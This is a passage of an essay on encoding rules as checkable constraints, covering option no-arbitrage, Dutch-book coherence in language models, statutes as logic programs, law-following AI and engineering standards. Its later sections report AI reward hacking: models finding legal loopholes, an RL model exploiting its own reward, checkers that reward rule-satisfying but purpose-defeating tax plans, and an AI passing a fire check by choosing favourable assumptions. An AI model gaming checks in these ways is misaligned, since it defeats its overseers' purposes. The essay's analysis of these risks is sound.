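Many options trade rarely, so dealers have to estimate the missing prices, and researchers have trained neural networks to do this. Traders usually quote an option by its implied volatility, the volatility at which the Black-Scholes formula returns the option's price. The implied volatilities for all strikes and maturities form a volatility surface. The shape of an arbitrage-free surface must meet several conditions, and a trader can profit from any breach. The table illustrates three of these conditions, assuming zero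 interest and no dividends.

| Condition | Prices that break it | Trade that profits |
|---|---|---|
| A call does not cost more at a higher strike | Strike 90 costs 9, strike 100 costs 10 | Buy the first, sell the second, keep 1 |
| Call prices are convex in the strike | Strikes 90, 100 and 110 cost 14, 10 and 5 | Buy one 90 and one 110, sell two 100s, keep 1 |
| Total variance does not fall with maturity | Implied volatility is 30% at three months and 20% at six | Sell the three-month call, buy the six-month call |

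The trade in the second row, a butterfly, never has a negative payoff and pays 10 if the share finishes at 100, so nobody should be paid to accept it. Convexity is also connected to the first theorem, because the curvature of call prices at a given strike is the risk-neutral probability density there. Where the curve is concave, the density is negative. Total variance, in the third row, is implied volatility squared times the maturity in years. It falls from 0.0225 to 0.02, which makes the longer-dated option cheaper than the shorter-dated one.

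The usual way to impose these conditions is a penalty. *Universal Diffusion Models for Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) gives the butterfly penalty as a sum of terms of the form

$$\left(\frac{c_j-c_{j-1}}{m_j-m_{j-1}}-\frac{c_{j+1}-c_j}{m_{j+1}-m_j}\right)^{+}$$

where $m_j$ is a strike divided by the share price, $c_j$ is the call price at that strike, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. With a share price of 100 and call prices on the same scale as the strikes, the slopes in the second row are −0.4 and −0.5, so the penalty is 0.1. Training minimises the error in fitting the data plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, and the developer chooses $\lambda$.

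Rodriguez Manzi (2026), in *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints*, trained six kinds of network to rebuild surfaces from which 30% of the points were missing. On simulated surfaces, networks trained without a penalty failed a convexity test at 43–45% of points. A penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ reduced this to 30–39% and made three of the six networks more accurate. On real options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the same penalty reduced violations, at best from 42.3% to 21.6%, but raised the error of all three networks tested by 24–37%.

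Rodriguez Manzi attributes the difference to real surfaces, which are noisier than simulated ones and have genuinely non-convex features. The test may also be partly responsible, because it checks whether total variance is convex in the logarithm of the strike, whereas ruling out arbitrage requires call prices to be convex in the strike. Total variance can curve slightly downwards while call prices remain convex. The penalty therefore also discourages some arbitrage-free surfaces, so encoding can fail for a mathematical axiom too. Even on the simulated surfaces used as the correct answers, the test flagged about 8.6% of points, which Rodriguez Manzi attributes to the coarse grid.

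A penalty also stops influencing training wherever the network satisfies the condition, because the penalty there is zero. Fitting the data can then push the network back into violation. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, add a second network whose outputs cannot be negative. They train the main network so that its constraint quantities, which must not be negative either, match those outputs. The constraint therefore continues to influence training even where the main network already satisfies it.

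Wiedemann and colleagues compared the methods on 251 daily surfaces for options on the Nasdaq-100, another share index. The penalty method left violations at 0.056% of the points they checked on the training surfaces. Their own method left none on these or on newly generated surfaces, and it fitted the data better, with an average error of 0.0069 against 0.010. They acknowledge that finding no violations on a fine grid does not prove that none exist between the grid points. Their method also left violations in tests of convexity with four or five input dimensions.

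A model can also be free of arbitrage by construction. Buehler, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *SANOS*, write each call price as a weighted average of Black-Scholes prices:

$$C(K)=\sum_i q_i\,\mathrm{BS}(K_i,K).$$

The weights $q_i$ are probabilities whose average outcome equals today's share price, so they serve as the risk-neutral probabilities in the first theorem. Further constraints link the weights at one maturity to those at the next. Any weights that meet the constraints give an arbitrage-free surface, so training only has to find those that fit the market.

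A no-arbitrage guarantee still leaves many surfaces to choose from. If calls with strikes of 90 and 110 cost 14 and 5, a straight line between them puts the call with a strike of 100 at 9.5. That price passes an arbitrage check. But Buehler, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *DYSANOS*, reject straight-line interpolation because it always gives the highest price that no-arbitrage allows and implies that the share can finish only at one of the model's strikes. They object that the method is unrealistic, and the no-arbitrage axiom does not cover realism.

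*DYSANOS* uses these surfaces to simulate how option prices change over time. Buehler and colleagues fitted it to 891 daily surfaces for S&P 500 options from January 2022 to August 2025, with more than 3.5 million quotes. Every surface it produces is free of this kind of arbitrage, but about 18% of its prices fell outside the range between the quoted buying and selling prices, even on the data used to fit it. The basic version also misses most of the extreme market moves in the historical data. A bank that used it to estimate its losses in a crash would probably underestimate them, even though the simulated prices would be consistent with each other.

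### Markets that break the rule

Real prices sometimes violate no-arbitrage. In Schachermayer's example, a dollar costs 1 euro in New York and 0.999 euros in Paris. Traders buy dollars in Paris and sell them in New York, which raises the price in Paris and lowers it in New York until the gap is too small to cover the cost of trading. On a million dollars the gap is worth 1,000 euros, so it can persist if the two trades cost more than that.

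Some apparent violations are faults in the data. Buehler and colleagues do not assume that the quotes they receive are arbitrage-free, and say that when quotes conflict, the data are usually misaligned. This can happen if two prices come from slightly different moments.

Other violations are real and large. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. On its first day of trading, Palm closed at about 95 dollars and 3Com at about 82. One 3Com share should have been worth at least 140 dollars, even if the rest of 3Com was worth nothing. To profit from the gap, traders needed to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, by borrowing Palm shares, selling them and buying them back later. But few Palm shares were available to borrow, so the gap lasted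 for weeks.

Traders who can set up such a position may still be unable to hold it. Suppose a trader can lose at most 8 and bets that a price gap of 5 will close. If the gap first widens to 15, the position is down by 10, and the trader has to exit at a loss even if the gap closes a month later. The formal theory partly accounts for this by considering only strategies whose losses stay within a fixed credit line. But that line can be as large as the strategy needs, whereas a real lender can reduce it.

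No-arbitrage therefore works better as a rule for a dealer's own prices than as a description of market prices. A dealer whose quotes conflict loses money to anyone who notices, even when the market itself breaks the rule, as it did in March 2000. A pricing system that assumed the market always obeyed the rule would have treated 3Com's price that month as a data error.

### Language models and sure losses

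Stated probabilities can be inconsistent in the same way as prices. Suppose a language model gives a 70% probability to "the Danube is longer than the Rhine" and 50% to its negation. If the model has to bet at those odds, a trader can sell it a ticket on the first statement for 0.70 and a ticket on the second for 0.50, each paying 1 if its statement is true. The trader collects 1.20, pays out 1 whichever statement is true, and keeps 0.20. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book. A result that closely resembles the first theorem shows that no Dutch book exists if and only if a single probability distribution fits all the model's stated probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is 0.10 in this case.

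*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, September 2026) used this measure to test small open models and then as part of their training. When all the questions had the same format, the median guaranteed profit was 0.024 or less for every model. The models were less consistent across formats. Betting on the gap between a model's answers to a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English earned an average of 0.15 against a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.064 against a 7-billion-parameter one.

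Dragonevskiy explains why ordinary training can produce such gaps. Suppose two authors contradict each other, and both write in the same two styles. If the author who asserts a claim wrote 80% of the text in the first style but only 20% of the text in the second, a perfect predictor of that text will give the claim a probability of 80% in the first style and 20% in the second. Training to predict text never involves comparing the two answers, so more data would not remove the gap.

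The remedy was to add the profit of an imaginary trader to the training loss. In the first experiment, the median profit from betting on a claim and its negation averaged 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only to answer factual questions. But half of the runs collapsed in one of two ways, both of which leave a trader no riskless profit. Some models gave every claim a probability of about 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer matched the truth.

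A second experiment therefore included an anchor, a penalty on the squared error of the model's probabilities for claims whose truth was known. A later ablation kept the anchor but removed the trader to see what the trader had contributed. The table shows averages over repeated runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Profit from a claim and its negation | Profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
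| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| With the anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With the anchor and the trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Only the trader improved consistency across formats. The anchor accounts for part of the improvement on negations, since a model that learns that a claim is true also learns that its negation is false. The full method did not reduce accuracy. The models answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% without the anchor and the trader. The models were small and answered questions built from templates, so the result may not hold for free text.

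The same tests changed how the low scores from before training should be read. The 7-billion-parameter model had looked almost perfectly coherent within a format, but Dragonevskiy found it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on most items. A model that assigns 100% to a claim and 0% to its negation cannot lose to a Dutch book, whether or not the claim is true. Part of the 7-billion-parameter model's apparent coherence was therefore what Dragonevskiy calls "confident degeneration". A model from another family was much more confident about real things than invented ones, as it should be, so size alone may not be the cause.

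Consistency has some connection with truth, because moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones reduces their total squared error whatever the facts are. For the two rivers, the nearest coherent pair to 70% and 50% is 60% and 40%. If the Danube is longer, the total squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if it isn't, the error falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The reduction is 0.02 either way because it depends only on how inconsistent the model was. A model that gives 99% to a false claim and 1% to its negation is already consistent, so the correction leaves its error at 1.96, close to the maximum of 2.

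The guarantee covers squared error, not the number of right answers. When Dragonevskiy adjusted an untrained model's probabilities to make them coherent, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation. On pairs that expressed the same claim in different words, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.8%, because making the two answers agree sometimes pulled a right answer towards a wrong one. Dragonevskiy notes that even a flat-earther can't be exploited through bets based on logical relations if their beliefs are coherent.

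A system can make its outputs consistent with one another by being wrong in the same way everywhere. Making them accurate requires outside information, namely known facts for the language model and current market quotes for the pricing model. A volatility surface that was free of arbitrage a year ago would still pass the no-arbitrage test today, but a dealer who used it to set prices could lose money on every trade.

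## Legal codes and what is lost in encoding them

The encoding premise, that people can write a field's axioms in checkable form without losing anything that matters, is harder to satisfy in law than in finance. No-arbitrage is already a mathematical condition, so anyone can check the code against the formula. But statutes are written in ordinary language, and if two programmers encode one differently, they have only the text and, if somebody brings a case, a court's ruling to determine who is right.

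### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of a rule with unclear limits, a ban on taking vehicles into a public park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A dictionary can't settle these cases, because the people who made the rule never decided them. Hart later called this the open texture of general words. Each word has a core of settled cases and a fringe where someone has to choose.

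Better drafting can shrink the fringe of unclear cases but not remove it. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo quotes Hart's two reasons why it is hard to regulate the future, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". A council that banned vehicles from a park in 1958 had never seen an electric scooter, and it had not decided how much quiet it would give up so that a disabled visitor could reach the lake. A longer list of vehicles would deal with the scooter, but somebody would still have to weigh quiet against access.

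Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart with a case that looks like part of the core. Some veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle on any definition, yet it is hard to believe that the council meant to ban memorials. If Fuller is right, a programmer can't encode even the core of a rule without knowing its purpose. A defender of Hart can answer that the rule does cover the truck and that the council should grant an exception. But then somebody has to notice that the truck deserves an exception, because a program that tests only for vehicles will not detect this.

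Legal rules also interact. Most are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless another fact or rule overrides them. Ordinary mathematical logic doesn't work this way, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more.

### Encoding a three-line bylaw

Suppose a town passes this bylaw:

1. Nobody may bring a vehicle into the park.
2. A driver may bring a vehicle into the park in an emergency.
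3. Nobody may enter the park after 10 p.m.

A logic program is a list of rules of the form "conclusion if conditions". The computer answers a question by looking for a chain of rules that leads to it. A first attempt at the bylaw might be:

```
prohibited(X) :- brings_vehicle(X), not emergency(X).
prohibited(X) :- enters_after_10pm(X).
```

Here `X` is one entry into the park, `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". In most logic programs, `not emergency(X)` is true whenever the program fails to find an emergency, even if nobody has established that there wasn't one. This is called negation as failure. An ambulance that drives in at noon without anyone recording the reason therefore breaks the bylaw. The coder could instead require proof that there was no emergency, but then a driver who gave no reason might never break the bylaw. The bylaw doesn't specify who has to prove whether there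 was an emergency, so the coder must decide.

Under the program, an ambulance that arrives at 11 p.m. breaks the bylaw even if someone records the emergency, because only the first rule includes the emergency condition. The coder has made clause 3 override clause 2, perhaps without noticing.

Defeasible logic makes that choice visible. A rule's conclusion holds only if no opposing rule blocks it, and the coder states separately which rules win:

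```
r1: brings_vehicle            => prohibited
r2: brings_vehicle, emergency => permitted
r3: enters_after_10pm         => prohibited
r2 > r1
```

At noon, `r2` overrides `r1` and the ambulance may enter. At 11 p.m. `r3` also applies, and since nothing ranks `r2` against `r3`, neither conclusion follows until the coder adds a ranking. The legal convention that a more specific provision overrides a more general one doesn't settle the ranking, because clause 2 is more specific about the reason for entering and clause 3 about the time. Nearly everyone would rank `r2` higher because no sensible council would want people to die in the park at night, which is a good reason but comes from the bylaw's purpose, not its words.

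Legal codes also have gaps. Suppose a walker enters at 9:50 p.m. and stays until midnight. Clause 3 forbids entering, and no clause mentions staying. The program can't derive a prohibition, so it treats the walker as acting lawfully. That default is sensible for an offence, since courts don't generally punish what no law forbids. Welfare benefits usually have the opposite default, so a claimant whom no rule covers gets nothing.

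All of these decisions are defensible, and the town could publish them, but like the ten-day threshold for the home office, they come from the coder and not the text.

### From British nationality to French family benefits

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a logic program for a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981. The Act suited the method. Its first section, for example, is already almost a program rule: a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a citizen or has settled there. The program could also list the rules behind each answer.

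Other parts of the Act were harder to encode. A newborn found abandoned in the country counts as meeting those conditions "unless the contrary is shown". Negation as failure fits this well, but the program has to withdraw its conclusion if someone later traces the parents and finds that they don't qualify. The Act also uses phrases such as "good character". The program encoded what follows if an applicant is of good character, but its user had to decide whether the applicant was.

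Later work in France focused on laws that are mostly calculation. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) discusses M++, a language for encoding the French tax code. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented another language, Catala, in 2021. Using Catala, a programmer and a lawyer work through the statute together and write the code for each article beneath its text, so the lawyer can compare the two.

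Catala's basic building block is a general rule with its exceptions, which we can write as

$$\langle e_1,\dots,e_n \mid c : v\rangle.$$

If exactly one of the exceptions $e_1,\dots,e_n$ applies, the result is that exception's value. If none applies and the condition $c$ holds, the result is the general value $v$. If none applies and $c$ is false, the result is empty, which marks a gap. If two or more exceptions apply at once, the program stops with a conflict error, which makes the clash much harder to overlook but doesn't resolve it. Had the coders entered clauses 2 and 3 of the bylaw as unranked exceptions, Catala would stop at the case of the 11 p.m. ambulance until someone ranked the clauses.

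Merigoux and colleagues encoded the rules for French family benefits in Catala and found a bug in the official software. Careful formalisation exposed an error that ordinary programming had missed. But the bug is also evidence that laws are hard to encode correctly, since it was in the government's own code for a law that consists largely of arithmetic.

### When people code the same law separately

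Programmers can encode the same speed limit very differently, even though speeding seems ideal to automate because the driver's intentions don't matter and both the speed and the limit are numbers. Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speeds that a sensor had recorded in a car during an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to detect violations and issue tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*.

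For example, suppose a sensor reads a car's speed once a second, and the car exceeds the limit during three separate 200-second stretches, never by more than 4 mph.

| Coder's assumption | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is an offence | 600 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit is an offence | 3 |
| One commute can contain only one offence | 1 |
| Police ignore anything under 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

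Shay and colleagues traced much of the variation to whether programmers enforced the letter of the law, punishing every violation, or its intent, tolerating minor ones. They then asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

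The programmers may have disliked their programs because the written limit was never the whole rule. The same four researchers argue in a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), that legislators wrote many laws assuming that police would be lenient and miss most violations. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A council that sets a 60 mph limit because it expects police to act at 66 might have chosen 65 if it had expected a ticket at 61. A program that matches the text exactly can therefore be stricter than the law as it has been enforced.

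Hartzog and colleagues want governments that automate one stage of enforcement to preserve human discretion at another. But discretion can be unfair, because an officer can be lenient with some drivers and not with others. A published 5 mph tolerance in the code would apply to every driver.

Shay's programmers had no legal training, so their disagreement might be a poor guide to what lawyers would do. *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (Alice Witt and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a two-week experiment in which legally trained people separately coded Australian copyright provisions. Agreeing on the key terms beforehand made their code much more similar, but the coders still made different interpretive choices. Witt and colleagues attribute these to the difficulty of interpreting statutes, differences in how finely people broke up the provisions, and the coding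 language. Agreeing on terms also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since coders who settle on a wrong definition will all make the same mistake.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested two popular remedies: choosing clear law and adding a lawyer to the team. They gave 15 teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked for a web tool that would question a debtor and predict whether the extract applied. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

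The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts for fraud, child support and certain education debts. Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so if someone owes $8,000 in medical bills and $5,000 in child support, bankruptcy can cancel the medical bills but not the child support. The rule for the education debts is vague. Bankruptcy can cancel them if repaying them would impose "undue hardship", and courts apply two competing tests for that.

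Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when a law student had helped build them. Some mistakes concerned the clear part. Two computer scientists read the extract as allowing someone who had committed fraud to escape all their debts by taking out a student loan. One said this "doesn't seem right", but they trusted their reading over their common sense. The computer scientists spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. One participant looked up "dependents" and found the tax law definition, which differs from the one in bankruptcy law. The participants did not recognise the errors in their tools, and the computer scientists were especially confident in the tools they had built.

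The participants were students who finished in about three hours on average, including a warm-up task, and nobody required them to test their code systematically. Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies that have refined their products for decades. The study doesn't measure how often commercial tax software is wrong, but it does show that clear wording and a lawyer's involvement are not enough by themselves to prevent errors.

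Giving programmers a settled interpretation in advance seems to help more. One group of Shay's programmers worked from a specification that had already gone through legal review, and their programs varied less. But the hard part of encoding then happens in writing the specification, and somebody with legal authority ought to do it. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) criticizes a road transport regulation for leaving this work to programmers. Software has to apply the regulation in every possible situation, so where the text is unclear, programmers end up deciding what is legally correct in place of legislators.

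The paper calls for such laws to be as precise as a mathematical text, and raises the possibility of making the program itself the official law. By definition, nothing would then be lost in encoding. But any bug would also become law, and legislators would have to vote on code that few of them could read. That might be acceptable for a tax formula, but in the park example, an ambulance would be kept out until the council amended the program.

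### Language models as coders and readers

Language models can now do much of the translation. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme combined a language model with a symbolic solver, a program that applies formal rules exactly. They tested variants of the system on cases under nine sections of US federal tax law. Accuracy improved greatly when the statutes had already been written as logic programs and the model had formalised examples of similar cases. Jurayj and colleagues also used real tax penalties to price the system's errors, and the best variants cost much less than the average American spends on filing.

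The Yale legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has a company that translates the rules for certain employee benefit plans into formal logic, according to an interview summarised in *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*. A theorem prover then works out what follows from an employee's circumstances, finds the shortest series of questions to ask, and lists the rules behind the answer. Shapiro thinks this suits regulations that already resemble code, but he warns against using it for negligence or due process, where a formal answer would look more precise than the law is.

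Better models should make errors like those of the bankruptcy teams rarer, because any bankruptcy lawyer could supply the right answers. But the text contains no right answer for the ambulance at 11 p.m., and a model will still produce one. If many firms used the same model, they would probably all get the same answer, and the disagreements that alerted Shay and Witt to a problem would disappear.

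Another option is to leave the statute in ordinary language. Padhye (2024), in *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods*, treats the statute as a program and a language model as the machine that runs it. Developers can then test the model as they would test software, for example by changing a taxpayer's name and checking that the tax stays the same. This avoids the losses of encoding, but it also removes the set procedure for deciding whether an output conforms, so a model's judgement replaces a rater's, as in Constitutional AI.

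### Law as an alignment target

The legal alignment programme of Kolt and colleagues relies on this ability to read law in its own words. Only one of its three pathways uses legal rules as the alignment target. There, a system complies with the law that would apply to a person in its position. Another pathway applies legal methods of interpretation wherever written guidance gives no clear answer, including in a company's own principles for its models. The third uses legal relationships as designs for AI systems. Under agency law, for instance, an agent must stay within the authority a client has granted and must sometimes ask for clarification.

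O'Keefe and colleagues defend a version of the compliance pathway in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents to refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the user. An agent that is merely loyal to its user does not protect other people in this way.

To build a system that complies with the law, a developer has to make choices that the law leaves open, such as which jurisdiction's law to follow. Most US federal courts use a strict test for "undue hardship", under which a debtor has to show, among other things, good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in two of the federal appeals regions, the First and Eighth Circuits, use a more lenient test that considers all the relevant circumstances. The same debtor might get different advice in New York and in Boston. In bankruptcy, the court's location determines which test applies. It is less clear whose law applies to an AI agent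 whose developer, servers and user are in three countries, and Kolt and colleagues suggest starting from existing principles for resolving conflicts between legal systems.

The developer also has to choose an interpretive method. A textualist, who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, would probably keep Fuller's truck out of the park, while a purposivist, who asks what the rule is for, would probably let it in. Judges disagree about which method is right, so a developer who picks one takes a side in an unresolved legal dispute.

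Some legal concepts also assume a human actor. A false claim about a product is generally fraud only if the speaker knew it wasn't true or didn't care whether it was. A checker can compare the claim with the facts, but it is unclear what would count as a language model's knowledge or intent. It may be more practical to prohibit a specialist system from making any false claims, which is stricter than the law of fraud but much easier to check.

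Kolt and colleagues regard the law as a lower bound because it doesn't cover many important questions. They also note that the law is sometimes too strict to follow to the letter, as when a driver speeds to get someone to hospital, and that some laws are so unjust that no well-designed system should obey them. That makes "lower bound" slightly misleading, because every acceptable action would meet a true lower bound, but on their account an acceptable action may occasionally break the law. This hardly matters for tax returns, but it could for a self-driving car in an emergency.

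### Purpose and loopholes

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "60 mph", from standards, such as "a reasonable speed". A standard is harder to check but stays closer to the law's purpose. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that AI systems should learn from the law's long experience with such ideas. In one of his examples, a user asks an assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000. An assistant following a rule to choose the highest-rated hotel with a vacancy would book it at that price. An assistant that asked what a reasonable agent would do might first consider whether the user was going to the race.

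Courts also use a law's purpose to correct its wording. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a sheriff had arrested a mail carrier for murder, and prosecutors charged the sheriff under a law against obstructing the mail. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover the arrest, because Congress could not have intended such an absurd result. A program that tested only whether someone had knowingly delayed the mail would have classified the sheriff as guilty.

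Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, warns that machines that take rules more seriously than the rules' authors did can find loopholes before lawyers do. A tool that reads a regulation literally to tell a client what it requires can also search for ways to comply with its wording while defeating its purpose.

In the earlier interview, Shapiro gives the example of the clothing company J.Crew, which found such a route through its loan agreement in 2016. One clause let it put a limited amount of property into subsidiaries that had not guaranteed the loan. Another let those subsidiaries pass what they received to companies beyond the lenders' reach. Each clause looked harmless alone, but together they let J.Crew move trademark rights that it valued at $250 million away from its lenders. Expensive lawyers take a long time to find combinations like this, and software is good at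 this sort of search.

There is some evidence that models can already find legal loopholes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law, none of them previously recorded as far as the researchers know. They published only examples they believe would do no serious harm if used. This shows that models can propose loopholes, but not that a German court would accept them, and the researchers say that courts absorb most exploits through interpretation. They worry that few exploits come to light now but that cheap legal reasoning could expose more. *Can we rely on law* describes a study by Wei Liu and colleagues in which a model trained by reinforcement learning found flaws in its own reward and also loopholes in social rules, which they call "societal hacking". The article expresses optimism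 that legal institutions can keep up if they adapt, but describes their present ways of closing loopholes as slow.

Boeglin's and Shapiro's claims are compatible. Standards carry purpose better than rules, but only if something capable of judging purpose applies them. A court does this after the event, with both sides arguing about what happened, but a rule checker in a training loop has no such stage. If a model produces an output that satisfies the encoded rules but defeats the statute's purpose, the checker gives it a full score, and training makes similar outputs more likely.

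A checker for US tax law would need to include the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction earns its tax benefits only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. The doctrine exists because clever plans can satisfy every specific section of the code. A model trained on a checker that omits the doctrine could learn to produce the plans it is meant to stop. To include it, the firm needs a person or another model to judge whether each plan has a real non-tax purpose. Either could be fooled, and they will see only plans that have already passed every other test.

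## Engineering standards and their assumptions about the world

Applying the economic substance doctrine requires judging why a client entered into a transaction, but engineering rules rarely depend on motives. Whether a floor can carry a load depends on its steel and concrete, whose strength engineers can measure or calculate. Engineering should therefore suit the checking premise, the claim that a checker has the facts it needs to determine whether an output conforms. But a program that checks a building works from drawings, usually before the building exists, and one that checks a car's driving works from sensor readings, so either program can apply its rule perfectly and still be wrong about the building or the road.

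### What a standard promises

An engineering standard has the form "if these assumptions hold, this design is acceptable". Suppose a standard assumes that office floors carry up to 250 kg per square metre and requires them to support 375 kg. A checker reads the drawings, finds a room labelled "office", calculates a strength of 400 kg and passes the floor. Ten years later a tenant turns the room into a library, and the full bookshelves weigh 700 kg per square metre. The floor may well collapse even though the checker applied the standard correctly, because the load is now far above the 250 kg the standard assumes.

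The standard has the form $A \Rightarrow G$, where $A$ is the assumptions and $G$ is the guarantee. In logic, this statement is true whenever $A$ is false, so a collapse under conditions outside $A$ doesn't show that the design broke the standard. The illustrator could have told the tax assistant about the relative who slept in the home office, but nobody could have told the checker about a library that a future tenant hadn't yet thought of.

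Standards differ in how much they leave to assumptions. A prescriptive rule fixes a feature of the design, such as a maximum distance of 60 m from any point in a hall to an exit, while a performance-based rule fixes a result, such as everyone being able to leave before smoke fills the hall. An engineer can check the first with a measurement but has to model a fire and a crowd to check the second. If people start moving 60 seconds after the alarm and walk at 1.2 m/s, someone 60 m from an exit is out after 110 seconds. If smoke fills the hall after 150 seconds, the design passes. But if the hall belongs to a care home and people walk at 0.6 m/s, the last person needs 160 seconds and the design fails, even though it still meets the prescriptive rule.

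The performance rule is closer to what people want from a building, but somebody has to judge what walking speed and fire size to assume. If a specialist AI both designs the hall and chooses the walking speed, it can pass the check by assuming that people walk faster.

### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care that turns "take reasonable care" into testable conditions for driving. One of its rules is not to hit another car from behind.

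One argument for proving that a self-driving car is safe is that road tests can't establish a rate as low as one fatal accident per billion hours of driving. A car that met this target exactly would still have about a 37% chance of finishing a billion-hour test without a fatal accident, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the car was any safer than that. The test would also cover 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and it would have to be repeated after a change to the planning software.

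Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at rate $a$ during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. If $b_{\min}$ is lower than $b_{\max}$, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so it is enough to compare the distances they need to stop. With speeds $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

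$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

The proof is by induction. While the gap is larger than $d$, the rear car may drive freely. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within $\rho$ and brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees no collision during that response, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to check that no such collisions occur.

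With both cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), $\rho=0.5$ s and $a=2$ m/s², the formula gives these distances:

| Assumption about braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car manages at least 4 m/s², front car at most 8 | 40 m |
| Rear car manages at least 6, front car at most 8 | 22 m |
| Rear car manages at least 6, front car at most 10 | 27 m |
| Rear car manages at least 6, front car can stop instantly | 47 m |

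Every row uses the same proof, with numbers that people chose. If the rear car keeps a gap of 22 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the worst case is a collision at about 28 km/h, even though the rear car obeyed its rule throughout. Sensor errors can also make the gap unsafe. If the front car is doing 18 m/s but the sensors measure 20, the true safe distance is almost 27 m, and the checker will still accept 22 m.

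Assuming the worst about every car would be safer but would greatly reduce the traffic a road can carry. If cars are 5 m long, a lane can carry about 2,700 cars an hour with gaps of 22 m and about 1,600 with gaps of 40 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the parameters, perhaps with different values for wet roads and ice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

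A public standard from the engineering association IEEE already covers some of these choices. IEEE 2846-2022 sets a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. A companion document advises developers on applying and validating the assumptions. IEEE's working group states that complying with the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

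### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Software had kept two of the aircraft's braking systems locked for about nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, as the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw found in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

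The two systems were the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both can be disastrous in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's designers therefore allowed the systems to operate only when the aircraft was on the ground. Software can't observe "on the ground" directly, so the designers used the load on the two main landing gear legs and the speed of the wheels:

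```
spoilers:  both legs compressed OR wheels on both legs above 72 knots
reversers: both legs compressed
```

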